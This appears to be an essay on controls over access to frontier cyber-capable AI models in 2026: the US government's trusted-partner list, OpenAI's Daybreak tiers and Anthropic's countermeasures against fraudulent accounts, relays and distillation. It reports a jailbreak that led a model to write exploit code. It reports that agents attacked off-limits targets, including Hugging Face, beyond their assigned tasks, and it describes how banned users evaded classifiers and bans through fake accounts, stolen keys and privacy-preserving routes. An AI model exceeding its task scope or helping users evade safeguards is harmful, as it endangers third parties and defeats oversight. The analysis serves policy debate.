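In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality. Passport checks would make a rule based on nationality workable, but they would require the lab to hold a great deal of sensitive personal data and wouldn't stop an American from lending or selling an account to someone abroad.

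### The argument over the ban

The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic concluded that the cause was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards, which Amazon researchers had found in Fable 5. The jailbreak had led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

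On 14 June, 54 security professionals asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the ban. They accepted that the models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but pointed out that other models, including Chinese ones, could also identify insecure code. They thought it dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders without a good reason, and asked for an open and scientific process in future (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*). One signatory, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, told reporters that he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't already pose.

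Officials feared that hostile actors would jailbreak the models and use them for attacks. They had some reason to worry, because Anthropic's own warnings had alarmed them. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, recalled that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Fable 5 was a model of that kind with filters added, so any gap in the filters would look serious. 9to5Mac also mentions reports that the White House was worried about China's access to Mythos.

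The security experts seem to have been right about this particular jailbreak, though much of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, and the government published none. Officials had a better argument about the general risk. Anthropic expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It objected to the lack of a transparent process set out in law.

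### The decisions of 26 June

Two weeks after the ban, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the company could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fatimah (2026) noted in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that it was unclear which companies officials would select. Glasswing's foreign partners had to keep waiting.

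The version with fewer safeguards came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. This order makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than Anthropic's filters.

On the same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model, and gave it to only about 20 customers, which it didn't name. It had planned an open launch but limited the release at the government's request. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". O'Brien reported that the administration had approved the customers, and The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that it was approving them one by one. These accounts are compatible if OpenAI proposed names and officials could reject them, but neither OpenAI nor the government published the procedure.

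OpenAI didn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It cooperated because it thought this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, according to Quartz (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then described the review as a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

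The government lifted its export controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and to report serious jailbreaks quickly.

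Lutnick's letter of 30 June removed the licence requirement for Mythos as well as Fable, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). That requirement had led to the approval process, which continued after the letter. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to the American organisations approved on 26 June, and said it was still coordinating with the government about the rest.

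### The trusted partner list

In mid-July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models. A White House official replied that it didn't approve private companies' AI releases (CNBC, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). This doesn't fully contradict the claim, because approving a model's release is different from approving its early customers.

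The administration finished the framework in early August and told a handful of companies that it wouldn't publish the text. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly read a draft and suggested edits. People briefed on the meetings told reporters that the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that posed a national security risk, but defined neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". A mixed group of officials, rather than one agency, would run the reviews. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it was unclear who the trusted partners would be or whether a foreign government could be one.

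In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Officially, developers and officials chose the members together, but the reporting suggests that officials had the final say, at least for the most restricted models. A company that wanted to join couldn't look up the criteria, the existing members or the test for whether the program covered a model. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) says that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that it was still secret on 10 September.

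The administration doesn't appear to have published the criteria or the list by early December. Anthropic had added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its tool for finding vulnerabilities, in August, so more defenders could benefit from the model, but direct access was still narrow. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for the current version, describes access to its predecessor as limited to "a small set of vetted organizations" and doesn't explain the government's role in the vetting.

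Congress hasn't settled the matter either. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would have a civilian agency oversee these models. She argues that people can see and question oversight there. The bill was one of three major proposals that had not become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

### What a government can check

A government can learn things about an applicant that a lab can't. Its intelligence agencies may know that a respectable-looking company is a front for a foreign military, and its immigration records show who is a citizen. It can also compare applications across labs, so a customer that Anthropic had quietly banned would find it harder to get access from OpenAI. Apple had no such help when impostors applied for enterprise certificates in the names of real businesses.

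The government can also consider public needs that a lab may overlook. Large companies are attractive early customers, but the June order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber defence tools, including covered models where appropriate. A small water company probably wouldn't have the contacts to get into a lab's own program.

A government could have these advantages, but nobody outside the administration can tell how much it used them. Officials approved more than 100 organisations for Mythos 5 within two weeks of the ban. Anthropic had already vetted many of these organisations, so the officials may have done little more than remove foreign names from its list.

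Government vetting also doesn't help much after approval. The lab still holds the logs and the power to revoke access, and an approved company's employee can still share a login. Vetting of partners wouldn't have covered the contractor in the Mythos Preview case.

### How the list itself could be abused

A company that wants to be a trusted partner may be able to persuade the people vetting it with a truthful application under its real name, whereas Apple's impostors had to deceive their reviewers.

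Favouritism is the most obvious danger. In June, Trahan accused the administration of "deciding company by company who gets access" without a law, a process or oversight. The government also had other business with the labs whose customers it was approving. It was in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk after the company refused some military uses of its models. Altman confirmed that OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake in the company. There is no public evidence that either relationship affected a decision about access, but such influence would be very hard to detect because the criteria were secret.

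Early access is also worth money. A software company on the list can find and fix its flaws before a competitor can do the same, and a security firm can sell what it learns. A 13-day head start with GPT-5.6 Sol probably mattered little, but some companies have had Mythos-class models for months longer than their rivals. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller AI developers feared customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval.

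All this gives companies a reason to lobby for early access. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advised prospective partners to deal carefully with the government, since they might get early access but might also have to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The labs have the same incentive. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, and Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) noted that open hostility with the administration could interfere with Anthropic's plans. A lab in that position is unlikely to fight for a customer that officials dislike.

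A rejected company has little recourse. The June order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. This wording is standard in executive orders and doesn't rule out a lawsuit under another law, but an applicant can hardly prove that it met criteria it has never seen. Apple, by contrast, publishes the requirements for its enterprise program. A rejected applicant may not even know who turned it down, because the lab can attribute the decision to the government, while the White House says it doesn't give approvals.

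Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because a published threshold might help a developer keep a model just below it, and a list of everyone with a powerful hacking model would be useful to thieves. Neither reason applies to the criteria for membership. The government could publish those criteria, give rejected applicants written reasons and let a different official review the decision without naming any partners.

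## OpenAI's Daybreak and other identity-checked programs

OpenAI's Daybreak, a program for people who use AI in security work, has a public application form and a checklist, while the US government hasn't published criteria for its trusted partner list. An individual with government identification, a paid plan and a hardware security key can apply for the lower of Daybreak's two tiers, and OpenAI decides the application itself. This process is much more open than the government's, but rejected applicants learn just as little about why.

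### From a pilot to Blue and Red

OpenAI began the program on 5 February 2026 as a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that restrictions meant to prevent harm had hindered good-faith security work, and said it wanted to relax them for people who could show who they were and what they did. OpenAI later gave an example of a defensive request that its default settings block. A user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, to check that a fix works. Ordinary GPT-5.5 either flags the conversation or refuses, and the warning directs the user to the program.

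In April OpenAI was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model that refused fewer requests and could analyse compiled software without the source code. *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names* (Tarre, 2026) listed 16 participating organisations, mostly banks and security firms. Five of them were also launch partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, so the two companies were vetting some of the same customers.

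Daybreak became the umbrella name in June, and on 10 August OpenAI divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for work that resembles an attack, such as penetration testing and developing exploits, and only organisations can apply for it. OpenAI mentions that some individuals have Red access as an exception. In late November 2026 the tiers worked like this:

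| Model | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Access after separate approval |

A Blue member therefore doesn't get fewer refusals on OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI is working on reducing refusals for Blue members who use Astra, but for now an independent researcher has to choose between the best model and one that refuses less often.

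The tiers differ more than their descriptions suggest. OpenAI tested how often its models completed requests for advanced help, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with standard safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Blue access relaxes the filters around the model but leaves the refusals that OpenAI trained into it, and the specialised models have fewer of those refusals.

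This test understates Blue's value for routine defensive work because it contained only advanced requests. It does show that a criminal would want access to GPT-5.6-Cyber rather than Blue. One prompt asked for a macOS program that decrypts Chrome's cookies without triggering the system's password prompts, which is roughly how some malware steals people's logged-in sessions. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered, but GPT-5.6 Sol refused even with Blue access.

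OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November and rated it Critical, the top cybersecurity level in its risk framework. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that an early research campaign with the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. At first, only selected Red customers had access to the model.

### What each control is for

Daybreak has seven main controls, and each deals with a different kind of abuse.

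The government ID check is meant to stop people who apply under invented names or come back after a ban. OpenAI uses Persona, an identity-verification company, to check individuals' documents, and considers signals such as the health of their devices, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. When an organisation applies, the person submitting the form must show government ID and give basic facts about the company. This improves on Apple's enterprise program in 2019, when an impostor could copy nearly everything from public records, because it ties the application to a real person. However, that person may still be lying about working for the company.

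An ID check doesn't show what someone plans to do, so OpenAI also reviews the use case. An organisation describes its security work, the workflows it wants to support and the OpenAI account it will use. A careful liar can get through this review, as with Apple's interview, but OpenAI can compare the written purpose with what the customer does later. If a firm said it would review its own code and then probes a stranger's servers, it has contradicted its application, even if no single request looks criminal.

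The hardware key protects an approved account from thieves. It holds a secret that nobody can copy off the device, so a stolen password is useless. Members must turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message. During registration, OpenAI also checks the key's signed information about its model to confirm that it is a physical key and not a passkey stored on a phone. The key also makes an account harder to sell, because the buyer needs the key itself or the seller's continuing help, but it doesn't stop members from misusing their own accounts.

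OpenAI moved the deadline for these keys. In May, *GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) gave 1 June as the date by which individuals using the most cyber-capable models had to enable Advanced Account Security. OpenAI's August announcement and Biometric Update gave 1 September for the hardware key, and OpenAI's troubleshooting page still had that date around 20 August. The later version of that page gives 1 October, so existing members evidently got an extra month. OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained the change.

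The key requirement covers individual accounts. Organisations follow separate onboarding rules, and their software often uses an API key, which anyone can copy. Approval per project limits the damage from a copied key. An owner of the organisation's API account has to switch Daybreak on for a named project, and the reduced refusals then work only with that project's keys. A thief who copies a key from another project, such as the company's customer-service chatbot, gets no extra access. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. If Anthropic had limited its contractors' credentials in the same way, they probably couldn't have reached Claude Mythos Preview.

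The company still decides which employees belong in the project, much as members of Apple's enterprise program decide who can download their apps. OpenAI does, though, leave Daybreak off until an administrator turns it on.

For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also uses an IP allowlist, a list of network addresses from which it will accept API requests. A stolen key won't work from any other address. The allowlist won't stop misuse by an employee in the office or an intruder already inside the company's network, and security firms are attractive targets for intruders. Riley describes the restriction as the default, which suggests that OpenAI can make exceptions.

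Another control applies to customers who already have zero data retention (ZDR), which Daybreak approval doesn't include. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI began testing Private Safety Processing, its automated search for misuse spread over many requests. By November, OpenAI required it for any project that combined ZDR with GPT-6 Cyber.

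Finally, some classifiers stay on after approval. They can block a request, slow it down or send it to a weaker model, and the model itself may still refuse. OpenAI said in its August announcement that Blue "removes those guardrails", meaning the filters that screen cybersecurity requests, but it says in its help pages that some system-level blocks can remain even for Red members. The help pages are more detailed and more recent, so they are probably the better guide. Keeping some filters makes sense because they apply equally to honest members, applicants who lied and anyone using another member's key.

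These controls mostly concern people, but an approved researcher's AI agent can also attack something it shouldn't. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face while working on an assigned task. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a hard assignment and places easy but off-limits targets around it. Without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked those targets in 5.51 percent of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07 percent, according to Riley. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber's rate fell to zero.

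At the same time, OpenAI announced that it was opening GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model with the worse record, to every Red customer. It advises members to run such agents in isolated environments and "strongly" encourages, but does not require, them to use a mode that reviews risky actions before they happen.

### What members promise

An organisation that applies accepts a contract addendum, which OpenAI printed on the application form. Under the August 2026 version, the customer can't share its approved credentials with third parties, and it needs OpenAI's written consent to share or sell the capabilities they give access to. It may give access only to its own staff who need it, and it is responsible for everything that happens under its credentials.

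The addendum requires customers to tell OpenAI immediately if they learn of or reasonably suspect unauthorised use, including use by their own staff for an unapproved purpose. They must also report changes to anything on the form. The addendum has no clause on monitoring by OpenAI, so a customer reading only that document wouldn't learn what OpenAI looks at. However, the August announcement lists monitoring among the program's controls, and OpenAI's general services agreement still applies.

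OpenAI can suspend or end a customer's access at its sole discretion and without a refund. It can also take the milder step of demanding more documents or imposing new conditions. Apple had no milder option with Facebook, because revoking Facebook's certificate disabled every in-house app at once.

The indemnity probably affects large companies more than any other clause does. If someone uses a customer's credentials in breach of the addendum and a third party sues OpenAI, the customer pays, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply. The clause deters the customers who were least likely to cause trouble, because the risk of an unlimited bill gives a bank a strong reason to keep track of its penetration testers but gives almost none to a shell company with no assets.

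Government users get extra terms. They may use the models for defence but not for offensive operations. Their contractors may use the models only for the approved mission, not for their own commercial work.

### The August error

Around 19 August, some members of Daybreak Blue lost their access without warning. OpenAI said it had "corrected a technical issue" in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts. It apologised for what it called its own error and told these members to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval.

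In the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user reported losing access after more than a month. Support confirmed the technical issue, said it had affected a limited number of users, and advised the user to reapply. The new application came back as unverified or ineligible. Support staff then said they couldn't restore the old approval or change the new result, which they called "definitive". Another user reported that after more than 20 messages with AI support, nobody could tell them their status or why it had changed.

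OpenAI hasn't said whether the error let ineligible people in. Its wording suggests it did, since a company that removes accounts after fixing an error in its checks has usually found that the error approved them. But the error may instead have corrupted the records of people who had qualified, and OpenAI may have found it simpler to recheck them all. The later rejections don't settle the question, because OpenAI applied its current rules, which it may have tightened since the original checks.

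The difference matters for security because, if the check failed, unvetted people got fewer refusals for weeks, and OpenAI should have searched their logs for misuse. It hasn't published how many accounts were involved or whether it searched the logs.

### Rejected without a reason

People had also complained about problems with the process unrelated to the August error. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a researcher at a large company passed Persona's ID check but was still told they were unverified or ineligible. The researcher followed the page's instruction to try again, but got the same result four or five more times. A colleague on the same team had got in after a few tries on different devices. The researcher suspected that accidentally starting an application for an organisation first had triggered a bug.

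OpenAI's representative replied that the program didn't support retries or appeals, and that staff couldn't override or explain a result. The researcher added that Anthropic had instantly approved them for its own program. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have known something about the application that the applicant didn't, but that wouldn't explain an instruction to retry when the program doesn't allow retries.

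OpenAI's August help page ruled out retries and appeals, but by November an applicant could submit again if the verification page offered another attempt. Support staff still can't override a decision or describe the checks behind it.

The arguments for both restrictions are reasonable, but they don't rule out an appeal to a small team of trained reviewers who can ask for different evidence, such as a letter from an employer or a record of vulnerabilities the person has reported. One argument is that if OpenAI explained each rejection, a criminal could learn which signals to fake next time, but the reviewers wouldn't have to reveal what had triggered the rejection. The other is that an attacker could deceive or bribe a support worker who can approve accounts, as fraudsters did with employees who had access to their companies' Apple credentials.

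### How many honest people a check rejects

Some wrongful rejections are unavoidable, and there may be many. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them intend to misuse the models. If the check stops 80 percent of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the rest, it admits 20 malicious applicants and turns away 495 honest ones.

Of the 575 people rejected, 495, or 86 percent, have done nothing wrong. The rates behind these figures are invented, and OpenAI doesn't appear to publish the real ones, but the pattern holds whenever honest applicants greatly outnumber malicious ones. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that an applicant is malicious, and it seems unwise to treat it as definitive.

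The check also leaves members hard to monitor. About one in 470 of those admitted is malicious, and the rest routinely work on exploits and malware too.

Now suppose that everyone can try a second time, and that the second result doesn't depend on the first. Only about 25 honest people would fail both times, but 36 malicious applicants would get in instead of 20. Real retries would probably be worse on both counts, because software that wrongly rejects an honest applicant's ID card will reject it again, and a criminal can come back with a better forgery. A human review that uses new evidence should do better than repeating the same test.

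A stricter check that stopped 90 percent of malicious applicants but rejected 15 percent of honest ones would admit only 10 malicious applicants and turn away 1,485 honest ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm 10 extra malicious members could do. Blue access would let them do relatively little that they couldn't do already, judging by OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, but Red access would let them do a great deal more. It would make sense to give Blue applicants the benefit of the doubt and keep the strictest checks for Red, yet the complaints about unexplained and final rejections come from individuals applying for Blue.

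Some honest people who fail the check will use a competitor's model instead, as the researcher with Anthropic's approval did, or download an open model that has no program to join. The check only delays them, but OpenAI loses customers and the public loses some of the reports of flaws they might have made.

### Has a verified member misused Daybreak?

No public report by early December 2026 appears to document misuse by a verified Daybreak member. This is mildly encouraging because thousands of people had joined, and a major attack that investigators traced to one of them would have been hard to keep quiet.

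The lack of reported abuse is weak evidence that smaller abuses haven't happened. Outsiders discovered most of the misuse of Apple's programs because the apps were on people's phones, where researchers could examine them. Only OpenAI and its customer can see a Daybreak member's requests, and neither has much reason to announce a problem. A software flaw found with GPT-5.6-Cyber looks the same as one found by hand, so the victim of an attack couldn't tell that the model was used. The program is also young. Facebook's research app ran for at least two years before reporters exposed it, while Red had existed for less than four months.

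OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and presents them as one layer among several. The company could tell outsiders more by publishing how many members it suspends each year and why. Apple's annual fraud figures are imperfect, but outsiders can at least question them.

### Anthropic's program and biology

Anthropic's counterpart is the Cyber Verification Program, which it rebuilt in early October 2026 around three access tiers and which absorbed Project Glasswing. A week earlier, Google had given its Gemini 4 Argon model to vetted defenders first. By that autumn, all three companies were checking who their security users were before giving them the strongest tools. This leaves a rejected applicant with fewer alternatives, and it makes a mistaken rejection more serious if the companies rely on similar signals.

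Anthropic chose the first organisations in Glasswing, while OpenAI's program took applications from individuals from the start. An invitation list is easier to vet, but it favours companies the lab already knows. Open applications allow a lab to reach a lone researcher who maintains important free software, but they also give it many more people to screen. The two companies' approaches have become more similar, since Anthropic now has tiers and OpenAI began GPT-6 Cyber with a hand-picked group.

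OpenAI has extended trust-based access to biology. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October for its life-sciences model, lists this access as a safeguard, alongside separate ones for biological and chemical risks. Anthropic's biology program of June 2026 would have lifted only the safeguards that members needed removed for their work.

Biologists are easier to vet than hackers in one way, because most people who work with dangerous pathogens do so in institutions with laboratories, safety officers and a published record. Independent biologists with no laboratory are much rarer than independent security researchers. But reviewers have less evidence for judging a biologist's use case. A penetration tester can produce a letter of consent from the owner of the system under test, but nobody can give that kind of consent for a question about how a virus spreads.

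Mistakes may also be harder to repair, because a pathogen that has escaped keeps spreading, whereas a company can patch a flaw after an attack. With the numbers from the earlier example, a lab might reasonably turn away 990 more honest biologists to keep out 10 more malicious ones, even if the same tradeoff would be bad for Daybreak Blue.

### Access through Amazon and through partners

An identity check loses much of its value if people can reach the same model through another company. Amazon has offered both Blue and Red since August through Bedrock, its service for running AI models in the cloud. The check still applies there because OpenAI requires Bedrock customers to enrol in Daybreak first (*Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026).

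Under the ordinary terms, Daybreak members may not resell access, pass on other people's requests or build that access into a product for customers. This rule predates the two tiers. In June, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* told companies to reserve a whole organisation or workspace for internal security work. The newer project settings let a company keep its customer-facing products and its security team in one organisation. This is more convenient but depends on the administrator choosing the right project.

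The Daybreak Partner Program is an official exception to this rule. Partners including IBM, Accenture, Cisco, CrowdStrike and KPMG can integrate the cyber models into their products and client projects, according to Fame Systems' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber and Expands Its Daybreak Security Program* (2026). OpenAI's help page refers members with external customers to the program. Neither source mentions an identity check on the partners' clients.

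The risk depends on what the client can do. When a consultant at Accenture uses the model to test a client's network and hands over a report, the person instructing the model still works for a vetted company. A product that scans only the client's own code is also fairly safe, provided it confirms that the client owns the code. The risk is greater if a product lets clients type whatever they like. OpenAI would then rely on the partner to check its customers, and the partner's sales staff have little incentive to turn anyone away. People OpenAI had never checked would be sending requests through the partner's account, as they do through a reseller relay, but with OpenAI's permission.

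## Fake accounts and resellers of Claude access

Many reseller relays exist because AI companies restrict who may buy their models. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and it doesn't support users in Russia or Iran. Someone in those countries who wants Claude can't get an account honestly, but can pay a middleman who has one.

### How a relay works

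A relay operator needs a stock of accounts, a way to pay for them and a server that forwards customers' requests. The operators that Anthropic investigated opened accounts under false identities and paid with stolen or virtual cards. They also used API keys stolen from real customers. They sent the traffic through servers or home internet connections in permitted countries, so the accounts seemed to belong to people there.

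Many customers share these accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a relay network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed a competitor's data collection with requests from unrelated customers. A reviewer who opened one of these accounts might mistake several people's work for one person's varied use.

In February 2026 Anthropic tightened its checks on education accounts, security research programs and startup programs, which it said fraudsters exploited most often. These programs probably attract fraudsters because they are meant for people without a long business record, so a new applicant with no history doesn't look odd.

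Relay customers also take risks. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold discounted "Claude" access but served a different model. Its software stole customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other relays. Some operators also save their customers' conversations and sell them as training data. The Chinese AI company SenseTime bought such transcripts. The studio behind the fake dating apps accessed Claude through relays in China.

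### Stolen keys

Relays increasingly run on keys that belong to legitimate customers. Many of these customers accidentally left a key in public code, a phone app or a website, places that criminals constantly search. A thief can sell the key or run attacks at the owner's expense. The lab's records attribute this activity to the owner, which helps hide the thief.

In the cases Anthropic described in September 2026, attackers used stolen keys for weeks. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A single French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen keys. The hacktivist switched between keys, mixed the traffic with that of the rightful owners, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

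Vetting the owners of those keys more carefully would not have helped Anthropic. Monitoring might have, since it is suspicious when a small retailer's key is suddenly used to probe political websites. But the lab can spot such a change only if it knows how the key is normally used, and a customer whose own staff test security systems may generate similar traffic every day.

Another Russian-speaking group's stated goal was to gain access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released. The group tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over the keys it held, then tried similar techniques on roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. It tried more than a dozen routes to the model, all of which failed, according to Anthropic. Vendors were still a sensible target, because those that test models often have access before the public does. The Discord group had reached Claude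 Mythos Preview through such a contractor in April.

### Copying a model through its answers

The heaviest known users of relays are AI companies that want to distil Claude. Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but Anthropic forbids competitors from distilling Claude.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

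By September Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese developers. It published totals for five of them:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
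| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was about 80 times the total Anthropic had reported for it in February. Some of this increase may be due to better detection, but the February bans clearly hadn't kept DeepSeek out.

Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other. Some of the accounts carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi too, so rival companies were apparently renting from the same relays. Alibaba used Claude's answers to help train its Qwen models and had Claude help build its systems for developing AI.

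Anthropic had already told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The letter was dated 10 June and covered 22 April to 5 June, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, well under half the average for May to July. Either Alibaba sharply expanded the campaign after Anthropic had reported it, or Anthropic later linked more accounts to Alibaba.

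Moonshot sent its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its Kimi model. Over ten days it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Spread evenly, that is fewer than six requests per account per day, about what an ordinary person might send. At Alibaba's peak, just over 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 each. A per-account volume limit could catch that kind of traffic, but it would miss Moonshot's.

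Moonshot's customers apparently didn't know they were using Claude. One was an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company who pasted in internal code and working passwords. Another, who Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about one person. Banning the account would not have deterred either of them, because neither had chosen to use it.

Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to another American lab's top model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. They chose these two models because they judged their safeguards to be weaker. Fable's safeguards therefore worked, but they moved the problem to a competitor and to a less protected model that Anthropic was still selling.

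Anthropic, which made these accusations, competes with the accused and supports limits on chip exports to China. It says distillation undermines those limits. It hasn't published the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check its attributions or totals. The general pattern is easier to believe because other labs have reported it too. According to Just Security, a website on national security law, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' answers.

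Even after a ban, Alibaba keeps the answers and any model it has trained on them. Anthropic's research suggests that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about either. The distilled model doesn't have the safeguards around Claude.

### The life-sciences platform

A platform for biologists came back soon after Anthropic banned it. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a virology grant application. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Although the classifier had blocked every related exchange, Anthropic investigated further because it was worried by the combination of topic and institution.

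Anthropic found that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life-sciences researchers in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. Many were virologists connected with civilian or military institutions. The platform routed its traffic through American infrastructure and used a zero data retention (ZDR) service to hide what the researchers wrote.

The developers were less careful with their own work, building the platform with Claude through resellers and fake accounts outside the ZDR service, where Anthropic could read what they typed. They described the researchers as customers who disliked having their requests blocked, and they added a feature that sent requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. Anthropic might have learned much less if the developers had also worked under ZDR.

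When the investigation ended in May, Anthropic banned all the associated accounts. It worked with partners to take down the relay networks and warned the other affected labs and government authorities. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the developers were using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the platform's users were still reaching Claude through ZDR partners.

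Anthropic hasn't named these partners or explained why the route stayed open. Presumably they were businesses with their own approved arrangements that forwarded the platform's requests along with those of their other customers. To close the route, Anthropic would have had to either cut off a partner and all its honest customers or rely on the partner to find the platform. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing for zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers is meant to address this kind of blind spot.

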